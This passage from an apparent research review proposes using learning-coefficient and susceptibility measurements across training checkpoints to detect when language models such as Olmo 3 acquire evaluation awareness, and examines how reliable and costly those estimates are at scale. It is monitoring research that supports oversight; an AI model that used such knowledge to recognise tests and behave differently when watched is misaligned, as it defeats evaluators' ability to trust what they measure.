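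However, researchers have looked at too few checkpoints to rule out a sudden change. Bharadwaj and Kirk sampled five points in pretraining, over which the model mainly got better at following the required format, from 0 to 68 per cent of outputs. One commenter called the difference between the base model and step 1,000 of SFT a massive jump. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a set of checkpoints published for the study of verbalised awareness, comes from a rerun of the first 100 of those steps, with the model saved every 25. These five checkpoints are too few to find plateaus, since Hoogland and colleagues used hundreds for a much smaller model, but they may show whether the change takes a few dozen steps or many hundreds.

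### Benchmarks that could supply an independent curve

Counting mentions of a test works poorly in a base model, which often can't produce orderly reasoning. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because researchers only have to compare the probabilities of the answers. The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD; Laine and colleagues, 2024) contains questions about what a model is and what stage of its existence it is in. Feng and colleagues used SAD to build a probe for another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, by attaching the answers "testing" and "deployment" to 280 prompts. On 120 further prompts, the probe ranked a testing text above a deployment text with probability 0.81.

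*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 released models on 14,381 questions, with several tasks adapted from SAD. Its category of situational awareness is broader than usual in AI safety, since it includes causal reasoning and planning. The task closest to evaluation awareness is "stage judgement", in which a model must recognise whether it is in deployment, fine-tuning or evaluation. It was the only task on which the median model did better than the human participants. Two tasks in the self-awareness category are also relevant. In one, a model chooses the plan it could actually carry out, for example persuading someone with thoughtful messages or with physical beauty. In the other, it picks the text it is more likely to have written.

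Li and colleagues tested only finished models. Running a few hundred such questions on every checkpoint would track self-knowledge during training without relying on a judge model or the loss landscape. The total score would not isolate self-knowledge, because it also rises with skills such as planning.

### A test that nobody has run

No published study appears to have applied the LLC, its refined versions or susceptibilities to situational awareness in a language model. The design below extrapolates from the experiments on small models, and no experiment yet supports it.

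Five sets of short texts could isolate a model's knowledge of its own situation:

| Set | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Self | a sentence that ends with the name of the model's developer | facts about the model itself |
| Other AI | the same sentence about a different AI system | general knowledge about AI |
| Not AI | the same sentence about a car maker | recall of facts in general |
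| Test | a request with signs of an evaluation, then a question asking whether it is one | recognition of a test |
| Matched ordinary | the same request with signs of real use, then the same question | everything in the test set except the signs |

The self set can be checked for false alarms. Pretraining text is older than the finished model, so it can mention the model's predecessors at most. New facts about this model can first appear in the training data during SFT, so a signal specific to those facts is probably a false alarm if it appears earlier.

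Matching the test and ordinary sets takes more care. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) reports that awareness in its scenarios depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario looked. A measurement that responds to odd tasks could therefore appear to respond to tests. Researchers should write four versions of each request, one for each combination of a plausible or implausible task with signs of a test or of real use. If the measurement follows plausibility under both kinds of signs, it isn't tracking awareness. Researchers should also keep tests of ability separate from tests of boundaries.

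**The whole-network LLC.** Measuring the network on the self set alone would mostly reproduce its general development, as happened when researchers measured a small language model on different topics. The useful quantity is the difference between two coefficients at each checkpoint t:

D(t) = λ_self(t) − λ_other(t)

Here λ_self is the data-refined LLC on the self set, and λ_other is the same for the set about other AI systems. Suppose three checkpoints gave these invented values:

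| Checkpoint | LLC on self set | LLC on other-AI set | D | Correct answers about itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 2 | 50% |
| B | 75 | 72 | 3 | 52% |
| C | 92 | 80 | 12 | 71% |

From A to B, both coefficients rise by about the same amount, so the model may have learned about AI systems in general. From B to C, D rises by 9 and the model starts to answer correctly. Even this rise would not be convincing if each coefficient were estimated only once. The change in D combines the errors of four estimates, so if each had a standard deviation of 4, close to the 4.2 that Hoogland and colleagues found in their regression transformer, the change would have a standard deviation of 8. Averaging 16 independent repeats of every estimate would reduce it to 2.

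Researchers could replace the ordinary loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, as Ji and colleagues did for brackets, so that each checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss. This also makes checkpoints from different training phases easier to compare. However, the coefficient then reflects how tightly the weights fix the model's current answers, whether or not those answers are true. A model that confidently names the wrong developer could have a high coefficient, so the accuracy column is essential.

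Computing the same difference with refined LLCs, for one attention head or MLP at a time, could show where self-knowledge forms. Researchers would look for components whose curve on the test set separates from their curve on the matched ordinary set, then ablate them and check whether the model gets worse at stage judgement but can still answer questions about other AI systems. Some components may compensate when others are removed, so researchers should also measure and ablate groups. A flat curve would not rule out new structure, since Ji and colleagues found that a component of a known circuit can become more influential without constraining more directions in its weights.

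**Susceptibilities.** These measure how a component responds to a slight increase in one context and its next token, which makes them the most direct of the three for recognising tests. For each pair, researchers would take the same answer word, "yes", after the test prompt and after the matched ordinary prompt. They would subtract one response vector from the other:

r(t) = χ_test,yes(t) − χ_ordinary,yes(t)

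Using the same word in both cases removes any response to the word itself. Gordon and colleagues' argument implies that the two vectors should move apart once the model responds to the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Because the cues that suggest a test could also affect the response for unrelated reasons, the control is to repeat the measurement with a question to which those cues are irrelevant, such as whether the request is in English. If a head has a difference of −3.0 for the question about tests and −0.3 for the question about English, most of its response concerns the test. If both are about −3.0, the head reacts to the added wording. Researchers should watch for changes of sign as well as growth, because Hitchcock and colleagues found a sign change when their network learned to resolve collisions.

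### Results that would count for or against

The most convincing positive result would be a change on the self or test sets that appears before the probe or the benchmark questions show any change, is absent on the controls, and recurs in a second training run. Researchers should define an onset before they look at the curves, for example as the first checkpoint whose value exceeds every earlier one by three standard deviations. Otherwise they could always find some fluctuation near the step where the model began to answer correctly.

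An equally large rise on the other-AI set would count against the method, and so would a jump at every change of training phase regardless of the text. If the probe and the questions showed a clear change while all three geometric measurements stayed flat, developers could not rely on the measurements for warning. A signal that appears at the same time as the probe's would be real but of little practical use, because probes take little compute. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports about six hours on Apple hardware for experiments covering 37 early checkpoints of a 1B model and 20 of a 7B model.

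The existing studies of Olmo 3 also allow a more specific prediction. If susceptibilities track the model's recognition of test prompts, r(t) should change mainly in SFT and hardly at all afterwards, as the probe's direction did. If they track its writing of sentences about tests, r(t) should change again in RLVR, as the neurons that Feng and colleagues counted did.

An intervention would be stronger evidence than any match between curves. Many SFT answers mention a test, so researchers could remove those answers and repeat the first part of SFT. Verbalised awareness should then rise less. If r(t) still grew as before, it would be tracking something other than the imitated habit, possibly the distinction that the probe finds. Researchers could also insert, at a chosen training step, documents that describe how the developers test the model, and check whether the measurements detect the new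 knowledge soon afterwards. Without such a positive control, a flat curve could mean either that the model has learned nothing about itself or that the method can't detect what it has learned.

The choice of model is a compromise between having awareness to detect and being able to afford the measurements. The 1B model, an early-training version of Olmo 2 with 37 checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps, is about as large as the models in which researchers have estimated refined coefficients and susceptibilities, but it may have little awareness to detect. Heidari and colleagues found a clear distinction in the 7B base model, and published checkpoints cover its pretraining. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), a study of how models learn language, used 21 Olmo 3 checkpoints from the first stage of pretraining alone. Baker and colleagues report that susceptibilities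 cost $5,000 per checkpoint for Pythia-1.4B. At that rate, 21 checkpoints would cost about $105,000, and a 7B model would cost more.

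## Whether the estimates stay reliable at frontier scale

The measurements proposed for Olmo 3 would be worth making only if an estimate meant the same thing in a model with billions of weights as in one with a few million. Researchers have only partly tested this, and the best tests use networks and sampler settings that differ substantially from those of large language models.

### Accuracy where the exact value is known

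Researchers can check the accuracy of an LLC estimate only in networks whose exact LLC is known. The largest of these are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same function, but many sets of matrices have the same product, so the loss has degenerate minima. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks.

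Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million weights, and their LLC estimates closely matched the exact values from the formula over the whole range. The estimates stayed accurate when the sampler started from a minimum found by SGD instead of from the weights that generated the data. Larger networks were harder to sample. For the largest networks, the researchers had to use a step size 25 times smaller than for the smallest and run 50,000 steps instead of 10,000, and some chains still diverged. The formula also gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect weight settings, so the true LLC where the sampler starts may be higher.

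Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this weakness by constructing weight settings whose own LLC they could calculate. Some were the most degenerate settings possible, in networks of up to about 100 million weights. Others were arbitrary perfect settings, which are usually less degenerate. The networks with arbitrary settings had at most about 10,000 weights, because calculating the exact LLC of such settings takes too long in larger networks.

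In a comparison of five samplers, two adaptive samplers performed best at the most degenerate settings. These samplers give each weight its own step size and shrink it where recent gradients have been large. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and their estimates varied less. Plain SGLD was right on average at some step sizes, but a significant share of its runs diverged there. The adaptive samplers also ranked pairs of networks by LLC correctly over a wider range of step sizes, and for detection the ranking matters more than the exact values. Their advantage was smaller in the largest networks than in those with 10 million weights.

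One of the adaptive samplers, based on the RMSProp optimiser, also fails noticeably when the step size is too large, because its estimates become absurdly high or the computation breaks down. Plain SGLD can instead return a plausible wrong number, and in a transformer there is no known true value to check it against. Hitchcock and Hoogland tried both samplers on an attention head in a four-layer language model, and only the RMSProp sampler's curves agreed across step sizes. This is evidence of stability, but several step sizes can agree on a wrong value.

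The errors also depended on how degenerate the network was. Plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at the less degenerate settings but underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive samplers clearly overestimated it at the less degenerate settings, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. Both errors exaggerate the difference in LLC between simpler and more complex networks. If they also occur in transformers, the LLC curve would rise or fall in the right direction but by too much.

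Deep linear networks are an imperfect substitute for transformers. Their LLC is always half the number of independent directions leading away from the set of optimal parameters. In other networks, half that number is only an upper limit. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, so the limit is 1/2, but its LLC is 1/4. Transformers may contain very flat valleys like this one, and the benchmark provides no evidence about how samplers handle them.

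The sampler settings differ even more than the networks do. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) reports the settings for recent experiments on Pythia-6.9B.

| | Deep linear benchmark | Language model with 3.4 million weights | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nβ (weight of the loss) | about 72,000 | 21.7 | 10 |
| γ (pull towards the checkpoint) | 1 | 100 | 300 |
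| Steps per chain | 50,000 | 200 | 100 |
| γ / nβ | 0.000014 | 4.6 | 30 |

The last row shows how steep a direction must be to count. Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, a direction with curvature h (the second derivative of the loss) contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

to the estimate. The full contribution is 1/2, and a direction reaches half of that when h equals γ/nβ. In the benchmark, almost any curvature is enough. With the Pythia-6.9B settings, a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes about 0.016. The tests therefore show that the method can recover the LLC when the loss dominates the sampling, but the published estimates for large language models come from a setting where the pull towards the checkpoint dominates.

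No theorem fills this gap, because existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance moved. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so networks with two or more layers violate this assumption. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a result that a closely related sampler diverges in such cases if it runs without limits. Samplers that stay near a checkpoint evidently often work, but why is an open problem.

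### Estimates away from a minimum

Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates at checkpoints that were not at a minimum of the loss, but left open why. Chen and Murfet propose that the sampler effectively measures the loss landscape of a simplified version of the data. To simplify it, they break the true next-token probabilities into modes, the same kind of data patterns that Gordon and colleagues later used, and drop the weak ones.

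Suppose a model has learned that "to" usually follows "in order", but not that a rare surname follows a certain first name. The gradient on the real data still pushes the weights towards learning the surname, so the checkpoint is not at a minimum. If we remove the surname pattern from the data, that push disappears, and the same checkpoint may be at a minimum of the simplified loss.

Their main theorem compares two SGLD chains with the same starting point and the same random noise, one on the real data and one on the simplified data. If the step size is constant, the two LLC estimates differ by at most about

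nβ · Q · A / (γ/nβ − M) + 2 · nβ · B

A and B are upper limits on how much the gradient and the average loss change when the weak modes are dropped. Q and M are upper limits on the slope and curvature of the loss in the region the chain visits.

For the Pythia-6.9B settings, Chen and Murfet consider a Q of 10 reasonable, based on gradient sizes in other large models. If we assume M is 20, the bound becomes 10·A + 20·B. The two estimates then agree to within one unit if, for example, A is 0.05 and B is 0.025.

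The second term gives a rough threshold for rare patterns. If dropping a pattern changes the loss on the tokens it affects by at most 10 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), B stays below 0.025 as long as the pattern affects fewer than one token in 400. If nβ doubles, B must halve to keep this term the same, so the threshold falls to one token in 800. Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature β as a resolution dial because a higher β makes the estimate sensitive to weaker patterns.

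The theorem requires M to be below γ/nβ, which is 30 here. Chen and Murfet found no measurements of curvature in large transformers, and the one figure they cite, for an image network with 270,000 weights, is 150. They suggest halving nβ and doubling γ, which would raise the limit to 120. But when every curvature is below γ/nβ, the formula for a single direction implies that each quadratic direction contributes less than half of its full value, so the theorem applies only where the estimate is well below the true LLC. The suggested settings would also reduce the contribution of a direction with a curvature of 30 from 0.25 to 0.1.

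The proof also assumes small values for A and B, which describe how insensitive the model is to the weak modes. Chen and Murfet argue only that small values are plausible. For instance, a network with limited capacity may have no gradient towards memorising more rare word pairs. The proof also needs large batches, which they call a weakness of their treatment, and it covers plain SGLD, whereas Urdshals used an adaptive sampler to estimate the LLC of the Pythia models.

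The main difficulty for detection is that the explanation works best for patterns the model has already learned or is nowhere near learning. While the model is learning a pattern, the gradient points towards that pattern, so the model is sensitive to it. If the pattern is common enough to affect the estimate, the checkpoint is furthest from satisfying the theory's assumptions while the new structure is forming. Chen and Murfet say they have not completely resolved the problem of the missing minimum.

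Using the checkpoint's own predictions as the target, as Ji and colleagues did in Pythia-1B, avoids the problem. This estimate may be more useful to a safety evaluator because it concerns the model's current behaviour, but the free energy formula no longer applies to it directly.

### How small the signal could be

An invented example shows what a detector would have to find. Suppose that knowing about itself improves a model's prediction by 0.5 nats on one token in 100,000, and that the structure behind this knowledge adds 100 units to the LLC. The average loss then falls by 0.000005 nats per token. The condition for the critical sample size becomes

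n / log n = 100 / 0.000005 = 20,000,000

which gives n ≈ 400 million tokens. About 4,000 of those tokens are ones where self-knowledge helps. They save about 2,000 nats in total, roughly the complexity cost of 100 × log(400 million), or 1,980.

By this estimate, a Bayesian learner would acquire the knowledge early. The first phase of pretraining for Olmo 3 used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and 400 million is less than 0.01 per cent of that. The formula has predicted the timing of changes in real training poorly, so this isn't a forecast, but it does suggest that rarity alone would not stop a model from learning about itself.

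Detecting the change is harder. If the LLC of the whole network is one million, a step of 100 is 0.01 per cent of the total. Suppose a sampler can estimate the total with an error of one per cent, or 10,000. To reduce the error in the difference between two checkpoints to a third of the step, researchers would have to average about 180,000 independent estimates at each checkpoint. Using the same random seeds at every checkpoint, as Hoogland and colleagues did, would reduce this number, but nobody has measured by how much in a large model.

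Published settings would not produce an estimate of a million. With nβ = 10, an estimate that high would require sampled weights with a loss 100,000 nats above the checkpoint's. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in Pythia's vocabulary gives a loss of only about 10.8 nats. Unless the sampled networks are far worse than guessing, estimates at these settings cannot go much above 100, however complex the model is.

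The rare tokens would also hardly affect such an estimate. If the sampled weights lost the whole gain of 0.5 nats on every one of them, the average loss would rise by 0.000005 and the estimate by 0.00005. Even a rise of 10 nats on each of these tokens would add only 0.001 to the estimate. For losing the whole gain to raise the estimate by 100, nβ would have to be 20 million, two million times the value for Pythia-6.9B. The estimate could still change if the model's learning about itself rearranged weights that common tokens also depend on, but then the change would reflect the rearrangement.

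Researchers can avoid this dilution by estimating the LLC only on texts where self-knowledge matters. A loss of 0.5 nats on every token then adds 5 units at nβ = 10, and a loss of 10 nats adds 100. The case for data refinement is therefore much stronger in a large model than in a small one. A weight-refined LLC could also help if the new structure is mostly in one component, because adding 100 units to a component with an LLC of 1,000 would be a 10 per cent step.

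The figure of 100 units is a guess, and there is no obvious way to improve it. Lau and colleagues stress that the LLC measures how hard a function is for a particular architecture to implement. They illustrate this with an odd single-weight model in which a random lookup table has an LLC of 1/16, while the much simpler identity function has an LLC of 1/2. Two frontier models could therefore acquire the same self-knowledge through structures with very different LLCs, and the structure with the lower LLC would leave a smaller step.

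### Many small transitions at once

The example assumes that nothing else changes while the model learns about itself. A sceptic may object that a large model goes through many small, overlapping transitions, so an alarm for new structure would go off constantly. If a network's LLC rises to one million in 10,000 steps of 100, and there are 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, about 100 steps fall between one checkpoint and the next. The curve could then look smooth even if every step were abrupt. If the steps came at random times, the number per interval would typically vary by about 10, so the LLC's rise per interval would vary by about 1,000 from that source alone.

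Murfet has replied that transitions probably lie along a spectrum of sizes, from the onset of in-context learning down to the storage of individual features in superposition. He compares studying small transitions to probing a physical system at short length scales, which takes more sophisticated instruments. He doesn't expect small transitions to swamp researchers, because they are hard to see at all. He sees the major open problem as how far down the scale researchers can get with a reasonable amount of computing power.

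This is a good answer to the worry about constant alarms, but it makes missed transitions more likely. A detector that misses 10,000 small steps will also miss the one that matters. Averaging more samples does not solve this, because it removes sampler noise but not the other real changes. Refined LLCs and susceptibilities can in principle separate the step of interest from the rest, but only if researchers have suitable texts or know which component to watch.

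Changes in the training procedure could also cause steps in the LLC. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to a lower LLC, even where the training loss was near zero in every run. They compared separate runs, but changing the learning rate or batch size partway through a run might shift the LLC for the same reason.

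### Cost per checkpoint and per component

Each sampling step requires about the same computation as a training step on a batch of the same size, so we can compare the computation used for sampling and training by counting examples.

| Model | Sampling per checkpoint | Training | Sampling as share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 3.4 million weights | 20 chains × 200 steps × 100 texts | 50,000 steps × 100 texts | 8% |
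| ResNet18 | 3,000 steps × 2,048 images | 30,000 steps × 512 images | 40% |
| Olmo 3, first phase (projection) | same as the first row, about 410 million tokens | 5.9 trillion tokens | 0.007% |

Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC of ResNet18 every 1,000 training steps, so the sampling took about 12 times as much computation as the training. Sampling is projected to take far less computation relative to training for Olmo 3, because training runs have grown enormously while the number of sampling steps per checkpoint has not. Each whole-network estimate would take 0.007 per cent of the training run's computation, so estimates for 100 checkpoints would take 0.7 per cent, which a frontier developer could easily spare.

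Refined estimates lose this advantage because researchers usually run a separate chain for each component, and each step still requires a pass through the whole network. For a model with 144 components, the number in Pythia-1B, estimates at 100 checkpoints would take about as much computation as the training run. With 5,000 components, they would take about 35 times as much, or 7 times as much with the shorter chains that researchers used for heads in the small language model (4 chains of 200 steps). Hitchcock and Hoogland trained their four-layer transformer in about an hour on one Google TPU chip, and the LLC curve for one attention head took about 15 minutes. All 32 heads would take about 8 hours.

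Estimating susceptibilities requires the same samples, plus the loss on each token of interest at every sampled setting. Baker and colleagues' measurements on Pythia-1.4B already took too much compute to repeat at enough checkpoints for a dense curve. Developers could measure a few components at many checkpoints or many components at a few, but they would have to guess in advance where or when the structure will form.

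The projection also assumes that short chains are long enough. Lau and colleagues recommend discarding all samples until the loss along the chain has stopped rising, and warn that even a slow upward drift can mean that the estimate is significantly too low. Chen and Murfet list two step sizes for Pythia-6.9B, 0.0001 and 0.00001, with chains of 100 steps and γ = 300. In a direction where the loss is flat, the variance of a plain SGLD chain reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−γ × step size × number of steps) of its final value, which is about 95 per cent at the larger step size and only 26 per cent at the smaller one. An adaptive sampler would move at a different rate. If longer chains are needed, the compute required rises in proportion to their length.

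### Largest models so far, and access to checkpoints

The size of the largest model depends on which measurement one means, and the evidence gets thinner as the models get larger.

| Measurement | Largest model reported | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| LLC with known true value | deep linear networks, about 100 million weights | exact formula |
| LLC of a whole language model | Pythia-6.9B | how well the model can be compressed |
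| Refined LLC, all components | Pythia-1B | one known circuit and ablation |
| Susceptibilities | Pythia-1.4B | clusters from a smaller model hold together |
| LLC based on regret | small convolutional agent in a gridworld | the agent's behaviour |

Ji and colleagues also mention work that applied this family of methods to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. They say that work at that scale lacked a mechanism researchers had already identified by other means, a standard for how far the sampler may move the weights, and a separation of the LLC from simpler measures of curvature. They supplied all three in their own study of Pythia-1B, where curvature accounted for almost the entire estimate. It is unknown whether this also holds for models ten or a thousand times larger.

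Only the developers of a closed model hold its checkpoints. The sampler needs the weights, the gradients and a sample of suitable data, but outside users can only exchange text with the finished model. Outside researchers therefore work with families such as Pythia and Olmo, whose developers publish checkpoints from training. A developer could store its own checkpoints, since a hundred checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, take up 200 terabytes.

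A developer could run the measurements itself or let outsiders submit code to run on its checkpoints. In either case it would have to publish the sampler settings along with the curve, because the estimates depend strongly on those settings. Without them, readers couldn't tell whether a flat curve meant that the model had learned nothing new or that someone had set γ too high for the curve to move.

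### Long reinforcement-learning phases

The conditions on the regret theorem exclude tasks where luck can lift a return above the highest expected return. Reinforcement learning also makes sampling take more compute. On text, a sampler only has to score a fixed batch, but to estimate regret it needs the model's own attempts at a task. The gridworld study reused old attempts by weighting each one according to how much more likely it was under the new model weights. This works for a path of ten moves. But if a sampled weight setting makes every token of a reasoning trace 1 per cent more likely, the weighting factor is about 1.1 after 10 tokens and about 10⁴³ after 10,000. One trace would then dominate the average, so researchers would have to generate new attempts for every sampled weight setting.

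Researchers would also need many attempts to estimate the average reward precisely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the model succeeds about half the time. The average reward over 10,000 attempts has a standard error of 0.005. With nβ = 1,000, the value in the gridworld study, this alone adds an error of 5 units to the LLC. If each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, the sampler has to generate 100 million tokens for one checkpoint, then repeat the work for each component. The gridworld researchers avoided this error because they could compute the regret exactly.

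The best achievable reward is usually unknown for open-ended tasks, but it cancels out of the LLC estimate, which subtracts the checkpoint's regret from the average regret of the sampled settings.

Researchers could avoid generating attempts by saving some of the checkpoint's outputs and measuring how far the sampled weights' predictions on them diverge from the checkpoint's own. Each sampling step would then take about as much compute as on ordinary text. The resulting LLC would measure how precisely the weights must be set to produce those outputs, but a model that had learned to pursue reward in a new way could have the same LLC as one that had only changed its writing style.
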